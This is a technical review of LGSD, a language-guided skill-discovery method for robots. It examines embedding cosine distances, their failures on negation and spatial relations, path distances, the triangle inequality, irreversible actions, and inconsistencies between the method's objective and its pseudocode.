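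If two descriptions differ only in their coordinates, it is much simpler to have a program read the coordinates and subtract them. This method will always put 0.3 nearer to 0.4 than to 0.9. An embedding can be useful only when the descriptions differ in their words.

### Negation, opposites and directions

Negation is the best-studied difficulty that comes from describing states in words. The descriptions "the gripper is holding the cube" and "the gripper is not holding the cube" are nearly identical in wording, but the difference between them is crucial for most tasks.

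In an example from Cao, one embedding model gave the news headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a similarity of 0.82 to a paraphrase and 0.94 to its own negation. Over a larger set of close paraphrases, the models placed the paraphrase nearer than the negation 77 per cent of the time on average, and all-mpnet-base-v2, a popular Sentence-Transformers model, did so 71 per cent of the time. A harder test combined negation with antonyms, so that, for example, "the drawer is not closed" was the correct paraphrase of "the drawer is open". With three candidates to choose from, random guessing would be right a third of the time. On this test all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 31 per cent, while the best model, which has seven billion parameters, scored 82 per cent. The problem is therefore serious for small encoders, but not hopeless.

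Part of it comes from how people build such tests. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) points out that a reversal normally changes a word or two, while a faithful restatement changes nearly all of the words. In its examples, the average word overlap (shared words divided by all distinct words) was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for restatements. A model that relies on shared words will fail such a test even if it is somewhat sensitive to negation. In LGSD, a strict template keeps the wording constant, so other changes would not obscure a "not". But where the language model departs from the template, a harmless rewording could produce a larger distance than a real reversal.

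Researchers disagree about how hard negation is to detect compared with other changes. *ALEE* (2026), which tests embedding models on pairs of sentences with one small difference, found negation consistently the easiest to detect. Swapped roles ("the arm pushed the cube" against "the cube pushed the arm"), antonyms and more general terms were harder, and every model failed on some pairs. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) calls inserting "not" the most challenging of its five ways of altering a dictionary definition, but some of the others replace the whole definition with that of a different word, which changes the text much more. Negation's rank therefore depends on which other changes are tested, and neither ranking shows how large a distance negation produces.

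*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces the weakness to the way language models learn words from their surroundings. "Open" and "closed" both follow "the drawer is", so they end up with similar vectors. The paper trains models further on examples that contrast a sentence with its negation. Cao keeps the model unchanged and gives more weight to the vector components that respond to negation. Learning those weights from 1,000 examples raised the average on the harder test from 59 to 75 per cent for the newer general-purpose models, but only from 32 to 46 per cent for all-mpnet-base-v2.

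Such reweighting works, which implies that the vectors contain information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found direct evidence of this in models that embed images and text in a common space. Adding "not" moved a text's embedding in a fairly consistent direction, by 31 per cent of the vector's length. If the two vectors are equally long, the identity above converts this shift to a cosine distance of 0.31²/2, or only about 0.05.

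Spatial relations probably matter more for robots, since many descriptions of a table would consist of relations such as "on", "in" and "left of". In *Translation from the Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026), participants sorted 30 cards showing uses of spatial prepositions into piles. The cosine similarity of the prepositions' embeddings did not correlate strongly with how often participants put two cards in the same pile. After the researchers trained a projection of the embeddings into five dimensions, the correlation reached 0.78. Thirty cards is a small sample, and a projection fitted to one set of relations may not work for others.

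*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) compared language models' internal vector for "above and left" with the sum of their vectors for "above" and "left". The cosine similarity was 0.39 in the full space but 0.92 within a subspace that encodes spatial relations. A sentence-embedding model may not preserve that subspace, or may give it little weight.

The problem also occurs with images. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) examines cases where models confuse left with right, or above with below, when scoring how well a caption fits an image. Its fix locates each named object in the image and compares the positions. Like the cube's coordinates, this replaces overall similarity with explicit geometry.

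Rewording matters even when it changes no facts, as Galliena and colleagues' sofa captions showed. Benchmarks can miss this sensitivity because their wording is fixed. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) scores models on altered versions of standard test texts. Four models lost between 5 and 12 percentage points on Banking77, a set of customers' questions to a bank. This is another reason to prefer a fixed template when measuring distances between states.

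### Is cosine similarity the right measure?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) argue in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that the cosine itself can be arbitrary. Their argument concerns matrix factorisation, a method that recommender systems use to learn a vector for each user and each item. The dot product of a user's vector and an item's vector predicts how much the user will like the item.

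Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the vector (3, 2). The predicted scores are 5 and 1. If we multiply the first component of every film by 3 and divide the first component of every user by 3, the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user becomes (1, 2). The predictions are still 5 and 1, but the cosine similarity between the films has risen from 0 to 0.8. Both versions fit the data equally well, so the similarity between the films depends on which version training happens to produce. Steck and colleagues derive an extreme solution in which every item has zero similarity to every other item.

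Their proof covers linear models trained with one common form of regularisation, a penalty that discourages overfitting. With another common form the ambiguity disappears, though they leave open whether the resulting similarities are the best ones. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems but do not prove it. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) adds that any invertible linear transformation of a set of embeddings keeps all their information, but most such transformations change the cosines.

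Bouhsine replies that the problem comes from comparing angles after training on dot products. If training forces every vector to length 1, the vectors can no longer be rescaled freely, and Bouhsine says that sentence-transformers are trained this way. The proof has a gap, because a rescaling can preserve the vectors' lengths and still change their cosines. If the two film vectors are scaled to length 1, and their first components are then multiplied by √1.5 and their second by √0.5, both still have length 1, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. Such a rescaling is hardly possible for a large and varied collection of vectors. A better argument for Bouhsine's conclusion is that the contrastive loss given earlier is computed from the cosines themselves, so a rescaling that changed them would normally change the loss too.

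Steck and colleagues had suggested training on cosine similarity as a remedy, so the two sides disagree less than their titles imply. LGSD is probably safe on this point if its embedding model was trained in the usual way. But Bouhsine also claims that the scores of sentence-transformers reflect genuine semantic relationships, which does not follow, because training can fix the cosines at values that barely change when "not" is added.

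Parupudi compared 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders and seven datasets of sentence pairs. On encoders whose vectors spread evenly in all directions, the best alternative improved the rank correlation with the correct labels by only 0.001. On encoders whose vectors crowd into a few directions, the gain was 0.055, and measures based on the rank order of the components did especially well. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) also proposes a measure based on order. The small Sentence-Transformers models belong to the evenly spread group, so a different formula is unlikely to fix LGSD's distance, at least on ordinary sentences. Parupudi's datasets do not consist of near-identical sentences with different coordinates.

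### Other ways to score a pair

TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) is an older method that doesn't use neural networks. It represents a text as a vector of word counts, with more weight on words that few other texts contain. Cosine similarity then compares two of these vectors, as before. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, use TF-IDF to compare states while training language-model agents on text-based household tasks and online shopping.

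Their method judges an action by comparing its outcome with the outcomes of actions taken in similar states. An earlier method compared only identical states, which left 30 to 36 per cent of steps with no comparison. When TF-IDF measures the similarity, every state in the group contributes in proportion to exp(similarity/0.1). A model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded on 90.6 per cent of the household tasks, compared with 85.2 per cent for the earlier method. Some of that gain comes from a second change, an adjustment for task difficulty, but removing the similarity weighting reduced performance more than removing the adjustment. The whole method added about 1 per cent to training time.

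Word counts suit these environments because states that share objects and places also share words, but they would work poorly for LGSD's coordinates. If each number counts as one word, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 are three different words. Moving the cube from 0.3 to 0.4 would then change the description as much as moving it from 0.3 to 0.9, provided the numbers are equally rare. Any change between cells would produce some distance, but that distance would not reflect how far the cube moved.

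A cross-encoder is a neural network that reads both texts together and outputs a single score. An embedding model compresses each text separately, whereas a cross-encoder can compare the "0.3" in one text directly with the "0.4" in the other, or connect a "not" with the phrase it reverses. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, use a cross-encoder to find useful steps in failed attempts at a task. It scores each step of a failed attempt against each step of a successful one, and a step that matches closely enough can earn extra reward.

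With the same size of model, success on the household tasks rose from the 86.7 per cent reported for the method Xu and colleagues built on to 93.7 per cent, and success at online shopping rose from 65.0 to 74.8 per cent. Scoring the pairs accounted for most of a 10 per cent increase in training time. These figures do not show that cross-encoders beat word counts, because Fang and colleagues used a different test set and the two methods use similarity for different purposes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that steps with similar wording but different effects can match, and that equivalent steps in different words can fail to match. They saw no clear improvement in preliminary trials on mathematics and computer code, and suspect that the cross-encoder could not tell a correct step from a subtly wrong one. Even though it reads two texts together, a cross-encoder can apparently miss small but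 decisive details such as a coordinate.

The usual objection to cross-encoders is that they require too much computation. Comparing 1,000 descriptions with one another takes 1,000 runs of an embedding model but 499,500 runs of a cross-encoder. LGSD avoids most of this computation because it measures distances only between consecutive states, one pair per transition. But a cross-encoder's score can depend on which text comes first, and two identical texts may not get a perfect score, so a program would have to average the scores from both orders and set the distance between identical descriptions to zero. A cross-encoder also produces no vector for a single description. LGSD needs one because, after training, a separate network takes the embedding of a written goal and selects the skill to reach it.

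One could also show a language model both descriptions and ask how different the two situations are on a scale from 0 to 10. The prompt can state what should count, for example that moving the cube matters and rewording does not. A current model would also easily recognize that 0.3 is closer to 0.4 than to 0.9. But the scale is coarse, and a model may give the same pair different scores under slightly different prompts. Caching would also save fewer queries, because LGSD needs one description per cell, while a direct comparison needs one score for each pair of neighbouring cells. With the six coordinates in the arm's prompt, a cell has up to 728 neighbours, or 364 pairs per cell if each pair counts once. The agent would visit only some of these, but direct comparison could still need many times more queries than LGSD.

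## Whether the language distance is a true distance

In the earlier example with three invented embeddings, the distances from A to B and from B to C add up to 0.04 + 0.52 = 0.56, but the distance from A to C is 0.64. The language distance therefore breaks the triangle inequality and is not a pseudometric. It does meet the other two conditions, since the distance from a state to itself is zero and the order of the two states makes no difference.

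The problem comes from squaring. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, gives the example of squared distances between points on a line. From 0 to 2 the squared distance is 4, but with a stop at 1 the total is only 1 + 1 = 2. Cosine distance, being half a squared distance between unit vectors, has the same defect. Schubert also derives a looser rule that cosine similarity does obey:

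cos(x,y) ≥ cos(x,z)·cos(z,y) − √[(1 − cos²(x,z))·(1 − cos²(z,y))].

In the example, the similarities are 0.96 between A and B and 0.48 between B and C. By the rule, the similarity between A and C is at least 0.215, so their distance is at most 0.785. The triangle inequality would limit that distance to at most 0.56.

### Why the latent space needs a coherent distance

The language distance limits how far apart φ may place two states, but distances in the latent space are straight-line distances, which always obey the triangle inequality. If φ must keep A within 0.04 of B, and B within 0.52 of C, then A and C can't be more than 0.56 apart, even though the language distance between them would allow 0.64. The agent would in effect use a different distance from the one its programmer wrote down.

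Rho and colleagues consider a coherent criterion crucial for building the latent space. They also criticise *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* for using a similarity that is not a valid metric. In that earlier method, an agent earns reward when the description of its state resembles a goal that a language model has suggested. The criticism seems misplaced, because the method compares each state only with a goal and never has to fit all the states into one space.

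Training is still possible when the language distance violates the triangle inequality. In the CSD paper, Park and colleagues proved that any non-negative function can serve as the upper bound on latent distances, because the latent space in effect replaces it with a pseudometric that is never larger. *Do's and Don'ts* (2024), a paper on learning skills from instruction videos, likewise states that the distance function need not be symmetric or obey the triangle inequality. For LGSD, the important questions are which pseudometric replaces the language distance and whether it still tracks differences between the descriptions.

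### The path distance and Claim 1

LGSD's remedy is to impose the limit only on adjacent states, meaning pairs in which the agent can get from one state to the other in a single step. For states further apart, Rho and colleagues define a path distance:

d̃(x,y) = inf over existing paths of [ d_lang(s₀,s₁) + d_lang(s₁,s₂) + … + d_lang(s_T−1,s_T) ],

where s₀ is x and s_T is y, and where d̃(x,x) is 0. A path exists if, at every step, some action has a chance of producing the next state. The symbol "inf" stands for the infimum, which is the total for the cheapest path if there is a cheapest one, and otherwise the value that ever cheaper paths approach. If the only route from A to C went through B, the path distance between them would be 0.56.

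They prove in Claim 1 that if φ respects the language distance for all adjacent states, it also respects some valid pseudometric for all pairs of states.

The first part shows that φ respects the path distance. Take any existing path from x to y. The straight line between φ(x) and φ(y) can't be longer than the route through the latent positions of all the states in between. Each step of that route joins two adjacent states, so it is no longer than the language distance between them. Therefore

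‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖φ(s₀) − φ(s₁)‖ + … + ‖φ(s_T−1) − φ(s_T)‖ ≤ d_lang(s₀,s₁) + … + d_lang(s_T−1,s_T).

This holds for every existing path, so it holds for the infimum as well. (Rho and colleagues write the argument out for a cheapest path, which may not exist if there are infinitely many paths, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it.)

The second part is meant to show that the path distance is a pseudometric. The distance from a state to itself is zero by definition. The triangle inequality holds because joining a path from x to z with a path from z to y gives a path from x to y, so the shortest path from x to y can't be longer than the shortest paths from x to z and from z to y combined. Rho and colleagues say only that symmetry holds trivially because d_lang is symmetric.

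Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) use the same principle in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* to learn the distance from any state to any other. Their method, QRL, pushes states as far apart as it can while capping the distance covered by each step. They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain determines how far apart the objects can get. LGSD also spreads states out under a cap on each step, so the path distance limits how far apart two states can get, as the shortest chain does for the objects.

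In practice, some of the chains may be missing, because the proof assumes that the limit applies to every step the physics allows, but training applies it only to steps the agent has taken. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) criticises QRL on similar grounds. QRL's limits cover a sparse sample of transitions, so the model has to infer how distances change along other possible motions. The paper's method estimates which changes of state the agent could bring about over a short period and limits the learned distance along all of them. It matches or beats earlier methods on a standard set of goal-reaching tasks. LGSD has nothing comparable, so two states in its latent space may lie further apart than the path distance allows if the agent has never tried the shortest route between them.

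### Smaller steps, shorter distances

Claim 1 does not cover the size of the path distance. Rho and colleagues' definitions imply that the same overall change gives a smaller path distance when the agent makes it in smaller steps, though they do not discuss this.

Suppose the embedding turns through 90 degrees over a sequence of states, in n equal steps. Each step has a cosine distance of 1 − cos(90°/n), so the total is n(1 − cos(90°/n)). The table gives this total and the sum of the square roots of the same cosine distances.

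| Steps | Angle per step | Sum of cosine distances | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 45° | 0.586 | 1.082 |
| 10 | 9° | 0.123 | 1.110 |
| 100 | 0.9° | 0.012 | 1.111 |

Every row has the same start and end descriptions, yet the sum of cosine distances falls by a factor of about 80. For small angles, making each step ten times smaller makes its cosine distance a hundred times smaller, while the number of steps grows only tenfold. The path distance is the smallest sum over all routes, so it will come from the route that changes the description in the smallest steps.

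Schroeder's *Quasi-metric and metric spaces* reviews a general method, dating back to a 1937 paper by Frink, that replaces the distance between two points with the total length of the shortest chain of hops between them. The new distance always satisfies the triangle inequality, but it can be zero between two different points. Frink showed that this can't happen if, for any three points x, y and z, the original distance from x to z is at most twice the larger of the distances from x to y and from y to z. Ordinary distances meet this condition. For squared distances the factor can be as high as four, so Frink's guarantee does not cover the cosine distance.

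Even a small violation of the triangle inequality can do serious harm, as Schroeder shows with an example. In one version, the direct distance between two points is never more than about 4 per cent longer than a detour through a third point, yet two points at distance 1 can be joined by 2ⁿ hops of length 0.49ⁿ each. The total length of the hops is 0.98ⁿ, which falls towards zero as n grows.

*Shortest Path through Random Points* (2012) gives the rate of shrinkage for a related case. If n points are scattered at random over a k-dimensional surface, and each hop between points has a weight equal to its length raised to the power p, the total weight of the lowest-weight path changes in proportion to n^((1−p)/k). With squared lengths on a line, p is 2 and k is 1, so ten times as many points cut the total to a tenth, as in the last two rows of the table. With p = 1 there is no shrinkage. *Balancing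 Geometry and Density* (2020) and *Fermat Distances* (2023) use powers above 1 because the lowest-weight paths then run through regions where data points are dense, and they add a normalising factor to cancel the shrinkage.

In LGSD, rounding stops the path distance from reaching zero, because each crossing from one cell to the next adds distance, provided the two descriptions have different embeddings. The size of the cells therefore matters more than the speed of the cube. With cells 5 centimetres wide and 60 simulation steps per second, the cube would have to exceed 3 metres per second to skip a cell. Halving the width of the cells would roughly halve the path distance across the table if the embedding turned smoothly as the coordinates changed, but would double it if every change of digit produced about the same distance. The tests by Deng and colleagues give little reason to expect smoothness.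 Without knowing the size of LGSD's cells, readers can't tell how much of the path distance is due to that choice.

Some changes can't be split into smaller steps, so their distance doesn't shrink. In the invented example, moving the cube ten centimetres gave a distance of 0.04 and switching from one sentence template to the other gave 0.52, a ratio of 13 to 1. If the cube moved one centimetre at a time and the embedding turned evenly, the ten distances would total only 0.004. The template switch would still give 0.52, because no description lies halfway between "The distance is 0.5 units" and "The cube's x, y position is 0.4, 0.2", and the ratio would rise to about 130 to 1. A normalising factor would multiply both distances and leave the ratio unchanged.

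Park and colleagues regard a similar property of CSD as desirable. Under their distance, the agent looks for rare transitions that it can't replace with a series of easy ones. One could argue something similar for language, since people often care more about abrupt changes, such as a glass breaking, than about gradual ones. But in LGSD, where the jumps occur depends on the prompt. A prompt that reported the cube's position from the start would remove the largest jump without changing anything about the robot or the table.

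### Taking the square root

A simple change to the formula avoids the shrinkage. Schubert lists two alternatives to cosine distance that are true metrics for vectors of length 1. One is the angle itself, and the other is

√(2 − 2cos(x,y)),

which is the straight-line distance between the tips of the vectors. It equals the square root of the cosine distance multiplied by √2. For A, B and C, the square roots of the cosine distances are 0.2 from A to B, 0.72 from B to C and 0.8 from A to C. The route through B now adds up to 0.92, so it is no longer a shortcut.

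In the last column of the table, the sum of the square roots for a 90-degree turn rises slightly, from 1 to 1.111, and then levels off. With the angle as the distance, the total would be exactly 90 degrees in every row. A path distance built from square roots can't fall below the square root of the direct language distance between its endpoints, because no detour is shorter than the direct route. In the invented example, the ratio between switching templates and moving the cube ten centimetres would be 3.6 to 1 however finely one divided the movement.

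Rho and colleagues do not include this change in their definition of the distance, but the loss in their pseudocode has a similar effect because it squares the step in the latent space. Schubert avoids square roots where possible because they slow down searches through large collections. A square root takes 10 to 50 processor cycles, which is negligible compared with a query to a language model.

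The square root has a disadvantage because it makes small distances larger relative to big ones, and some small distances come from stray changes in wording. Suppose that writing "object" instead of "cube" produces a cosine distance of 0.0025. That is a sixteenth of the 0.04 for moving the cube ten centimetres, but a quarter after taking square roots. The new formula is a valid distance between embeddings, but it can't correct an embedding model that is sensitive to the wrong changes.

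### Actions that the agent cannot undo

The path distance may not be symmetric, even though each single-step distance is. It counts only paths that exist, and a path may exist in one direction only. Symmetry is therefore less trivial than Rho and colleagues suggest.

In the earlier example, an arm pushes a cube off the table and can't reach the floor. If the descriptions before and after are 0.05 apart, the path distance from the table to the floor is at most 0.05. There is no path back, so the distance from the floor to the table is infinite, by the usual convention for an infimum over no paths. Symmetry can also fail when both directions are possible. An arm might shut a drawer in one move of length 0.05 but have to press a release before reopening it, which makes the path back 0.08 long. In either case, the path distance in the proof is not symmetric, so it is not a pseudometric.

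Taking the smaller of the two path distances can break the triangle inequality again. Suppose the cube starts on one of two tables and can fall from either to the same spot on the floor, a path distance of 0.05. The smaller value is then 0.05 between each table and the floor, but infinite between the two tables, because the arm can't move the cube from one to the other.

Claim 1 can be repaired using the CSD proof, in which Park and colleagues take the smaller of the distances in the two directions for each step, not for the whole path. For LGSD, this means treating each possible step as if the agent could also take it backwards. The two tables are then at most 0.10 apart. The inequality in the first part of the proof still holds because the latent distance between two adjacent states is the same in both directions. Claim 1 is therefore correct as long as every state is connected to every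 other by these two-way steps, but with a different path distance from the one Rho and colleagues define.

The repaired distance is valid but may not be what a user wants. It keeps the two tables within 0.10 of each other in the latent space, however different their descriptions are, only because the cube can fall off both. Park and colleagues warn in the CSD paper that making a distance symmetric may not be ideal in environments with many irreversible transitions, and they suggest imposing the limit in only one direction.

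Researchers who study how to reach goals often drop the requirement of symmetry. They use "quasimetric" for a distance that is zero from a state to itself and obeys the triangle inequality, but may differ with direction. (Schroeder uses the same word for a symmetric distance with a weaker triangle inequality.) Wang and colleagues show that the lowest cost of getting from one state to another is always a quasimetric in the first sense, and that every such quasimetric is the lowest cost in some environment. The path distance in LGSD is also a quasimetric in the first sense if we allow infinite values.

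Wang and colleagues trained QRL with and without a symmetric distance on MountainCar, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The average score for reaching nine different states was 85.6 without symmetry and 73.3 with it, where 100 is the best possible. Symmetry made almost no difference to reaching the top of the hill, where the same training on many goals scored 95.9 without it and 96.1 with it. Skill discovery is more like the nine-state task, because the agent has to learn to reach many different states. But MountainCar is a small environment with strongly one-way dynamics, while pushing a cube around the middle of a table is mostly reversible.

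*Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) reviews ways to build a quasimetric into a latent space, including a simple one made from rectified linear units, which replace negative numbers with zero. On a single axis, max(0, y − x) gives a positive distance for moving up and zero for moving down. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) uses a network whose structure guarantees the triangle inequality, so training doesn't have to enforce it. In the METRA paper, Park and colleagues suggest replacing their latent space's straight-line distance with a quasimetric, but leave this for future work. The same replacement would let LGSD's latent space represent a fall as easy and the return as difficult or impossible. However, the single-step distances would remain symmetric, so breaking a glass and repairing it would still have equal distances if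 the agent could do each in one step.

### Identical descriptions, different positions

The path distance can also be larger than the language distance. Suppose the cube is at the same position in two states, but stands upright in one and lies on its side in the other. The arm's descriptions omit orientation, so the language distance between the two states is zero.

If the arm can push but not lift, it has to tip the cube over an edge, which moves the cube's centre by one cube width, and then push it back. The description changes by 0.04 on the way out and by another 0.04 on the way back, so the path distance is 0.08. If the arm could instead lift the cube straight up, turn it and put it down, the description would never change, because it doesn't mention height either, and the path distance would be zero. The path distance between two states therefore depends on what the robot can do as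 well as on how the language model describes them.

This example also follows from the definitions. In CSD, a direct hop between any two states counts as a path, so the path distance can never exceed the original distance. LGSD allows only existing paths, and Rho and colleagues note that its path distance is therefore no longer a lower bound for d_lang. They do not mention that this undermines their earlier statement that the latent distance between two states never exceeds their language distance. That statement holds when the limit applies to every pair of states, but when the limit applies only to adjacent states, φ may place the upright cube and the tipped cube up to 0.08 apart.

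This may be an advantage, because tipping the cube over is a real change that the prompt left out. But the 0.08 measures the detour rather than the tipping, so it would be larger if the arm had to push the cube further to get it back into position. A user who selects skills by describing a goal also can't use the separation, because both states have the same description and therefore the same embedding.

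## How the distance shapes a learned latent space

The language distance is not itself a reward in LGSD. It only limits how far apart φ may place two states. The objective that Rho and colleagues arrive at is

maximise E[ Σₜ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ))·z ]

subject to ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ d_lang(s, s′) for all adjacent states s and s′.

E is the average over skills and episodes, and the sum runs over the steps of an episode. The dot product is large when a step in the latent space is long and points the same way as z. Training increases the sum by adjusting φ so that the states the agent visits under z lie further along z, and by adjusting the policy so that the agent visits such states.

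Most of the sum cancels. Each intermediate φ(sₜ) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z, where s_T is the last state. Rho and colleagues write that the objective leads to a greater language distance travelled along the trajectory, but only net movement pays. If the cube crosses the border between two cells a hundred times, it covers language distance each time, yet the arm earns nothing for it overall. (In practice the agent discounts future rewards by 1 per cent per step, so a step out followed at once by a step back leaves 1 per cent of the reward.)

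### From a measure of dependence to a reward

The objective is a simplified form of a quantity similar to mutual information. Mutual information compares p(s,z), the joint probability of a state and a skill, with p(s)p(z), the probability the pair would have if the skill had no influence on the state. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes no account of how far apart the states are. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) proposed using the Wasserstein distance instead:

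I_W(S;Z) = W(p(s,z), p(s)p(z)).

If two skills are equally likely, and one leaves the cube on the left while the other leaves it on the right, the joint distribution puts half its earth on "left, skill 1" and half on "right, skill 2". If the skills had no influence, each of the four combinations would hold a quarter. We can turn the first distribution into the second by moving a quarter of the earth from left to right for skill 1 and a quarter from right to left for skill 2. The work is half the distance between the two positions, provided that moving earth between positions takes less work than moving it between skills. As long as that holds, doubling the distance doubles the work, while the mutual information stays at log 2.

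Computing this for a robot is much harder. Rho and colleagues follow the derivation in the METRA paper, which goes from the Wasserstein dependency measure to the objective in these steps:

1. *Rewrite the distance as a maximum.* By a theorem called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, I_W equals the largest possible value of E[f(s,z)] under p(s,z) minus E[f(s,z)] under p(s)p(z). The function f must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its values at two points never differ by more than the distance between the points. This step is exact.
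2. *Split f into a product, φ(s)·h(z).* Training f directly would require extra samples of z for every reward. With enough dimensions the product can represent any f, but LGSD uses two dimensions for Ant and three for the arm. The derivation also puts separate Lipschitz limits on φ and h, which Park and colleagues acknowledge is not equivalent to the original limit on f.
3. *Count only the last state of each episode.*
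4. *Replace h(z) with z itself.* According to Park and colleagues, the objective then considers only behaviours that move in a straight line through the latent space, which may restrict their diversity.
5. *Draw z from a distribution with mean zero.* The second expectation then vanishes. So does the average of φ(s₀)·z, because the starting state doesn't depend on the skill, and subtracting it changes nothing. What remains is the average of (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z, which is the sum in the objective.

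Counting only the last state has the clearest consequence for meaning. An arm that opens a drawer and shuts it again ends where it began and earns no reward, though an observer would call that a skill. Rho and colleagues suggest comparing whole trajectories in future work. The derivation also assumes that the distance obeys the triangle inequality, so it holds for LGSD only if the repaired path distance replaces d_lang.

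### One round of training

At the start of an episode, the program draws z from a normal distribution with mean zero. The policy chooses an action, the simulator returns the next state s′, and the language model or the cache supplies descriptions of s and s′. The program then computes the reward (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z, embeds the descriptions and calculates d_lang. It stores all this with the transition.

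After collecting a set of episodes, the program updates φ, a multiplier λ, the policy and a network ψ, which later turns a described goal into a skill. The first two updates enforce the limit through a method called dual gradient descent. Call the amount by which a step falls short of its limit the slack, which is negative if the step is too long. The program changes φ to increase the average of

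(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z + λ·min(ε, slack),

and changes λ to decrease the average of λ·min(ε, slack). The multiplier works like a price on breaking the limit. If steps are too long on average, λ rises, and the next updates to φ shorten them. If they are within their limits, λ falls and φ can spread the states out again. The small constant ε caps the credit that a step earns for staying within its limit. METRA sets it to 0.001. Rho and colleagues start λ at 300 but do not list their ε.

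LGSD trains its policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, but limits how far each update can move the policy from the one that collected the data. PPO normally learns only from recent episodes, while METRA also reuses old ones. Park, Oh and colleagues attribute the shifting meaning of z in METRA partly to that reuse, because an old episode keeps its original z even after φ has changed and would assign it a different one. LGSD should have less of this problem, though φ still changes while the policy is learning from it.

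LGSD also avoids a problem that Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026) describe in *COLLIE*, their work on skill discovery with human feedback. Their limit on latent steps initially included a signal that changed as feedback came in. They say this made training unstable, so they moved the signal into the reward. LGSD caches its descriptions, so the language distance between two given states stays the same throughout training.

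### A squared length in the pseudocode

In the earlier invented example, moving the cube ten centimetres gives a language distance of 0.04. Suppose z = (1, 0) and φ currently maps this move to a step of (0.15, 0.10). The reward is 0.15 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.15. The step's length is √(0.15² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.18, more than four times the limit of 0.04. The slack is 0.04 − 0.18 = −0.14, and with λ at 300 the penalty is 42, far more than the reward. Training would shorten the step to about 0.04, which would also cap the reward for this transition at about 0.04.

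This is how the objective in the text works. The pseudocode at the end of the paper instead defines the slack as

d_lang(s, s′) − ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖².

The squared length of the step is 0.0325, so the slack is +0.0075 and the step passes. Because the pseudocode compares the squared length with the language distance, a step can be as long as the square root of that distance, which is 0.2 here.

The square in LGSD's pseudocode probably comes from METRA. METRA's pseudocode also squares the length, but this doesn't change the constraint because the limit is always 1, and a length is at most 1 exactly when its square is. Luan and colleagues likewise state a limit of 1 on the plain length and train with the squared length. LGSD replaces the 1 with d_lang, so the two forms are no longer equivalent, and its pseudocode would have to square d_lang as well to match the text. In *Guiding Skill Discovery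 with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) write out the same updates for an arbitrary distance and use the plain length.

An arm could learn quite different things from the two versions. By the earlier arithmetic, when a cube is pushed ten centimetres in ten equal steps, the switch of sentence template is worth about 130 times as much as the push under the text's rule, but only 3.6 times as much under the pseudocode's. Under the text's rule, an arm that has nudged the cube therefore has little to gain by pushing it further.

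It is unclear which version Rho and colleagues ran. Their project page has a video and a citation but mentions no code, and the conference's page for the paper lists a supplementary file without describing its contents. Comparing the lengths of latent steps with the corresponding language distances would show which version they used, but the paper plots latent trajectories without those distances. Park and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, both released their code.

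### A ceiling without a floor

In either version, if φ respects the limit, an agent can't move far in the latent space without covering language distance. But a large language distance doesn't force φ to separate two states, and a function that sent every state to the same point would satisfy every limit. Only the objective makes φ separate states, and it does so only for differences that the agent can produce by following z.

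Rho and colleagues write that maximising distance in the latent space also maximises d_lang. This claim is too strong, because the agent may miss large language distances that φ does not represent.

The reward for a transition can't exceed the length of z times the longest step allowed, so the limit has the strongest effect when it is zero. This happens when the description stays the same. A φ that respects the limit must then map both states to the same point, and the reward is zero whatever the arm does. The prompt therefore affects what the policy learns by determining what the descriptions mention.

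When the limit is above zero, there are too few latent dimensions to represent every change equally. Park and colleagues expect METRA's φ to use its dimensions for the parts of the state space that spread out furthest. They prove that, under several simplifying assumptions, a version of METRA is equivalent to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. METRA measures spread in time steps, while LGSD measures it in language distance, so a change that alters the description can still be left out of the latent space if it produces less language distance than other changes.

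Two states can lie close together in the latent space even when their descriptions are very different. For example, an agent with a two-dimensional latent space might control an arm that can push a cube around a table and knock over a glass. The cube's two coordinates may take up both dimensions. The descriptions "the glass is standing" and "the glass is broken" could be 0.3 apart, and φ could still put both states at the same point if the cube's movements offer more reward. The agent would then have no incentive to break the glass or to leave it alone.

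The overall scale of the language distances matters much less. If a different embedding model doubled all of them, φ could stretch the latent space to match. Apart from a slight error due to the fixed ε, every reward would grow by the same factor and the best policy would stay the same. The choice of embedding model affects the skills mainly by changing the relative sizes of the distances.

### One multiplier for every transition

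The objective has a separate limit for every pair of adjacent states, and enforcing them strictly would require a separate multiplier for each, but METRA and LGSD use a single multiplier, λ. Zheng and colleagues argue that METRA therefore solves a different problem, in which only the average squared length has to be at most 1. They prove that the best φ for this problem has an average of exactly 1, because if the average were lower, scaling up φ would increase the objective.

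To check this, Zheng and colleagues trained METRA on Ant for 20 million steps and sampled 10,000 transitions. The squared length averaged 0.9884, but individual values were spread out, so they conclude that φ does not satisfy the limit for every pair.

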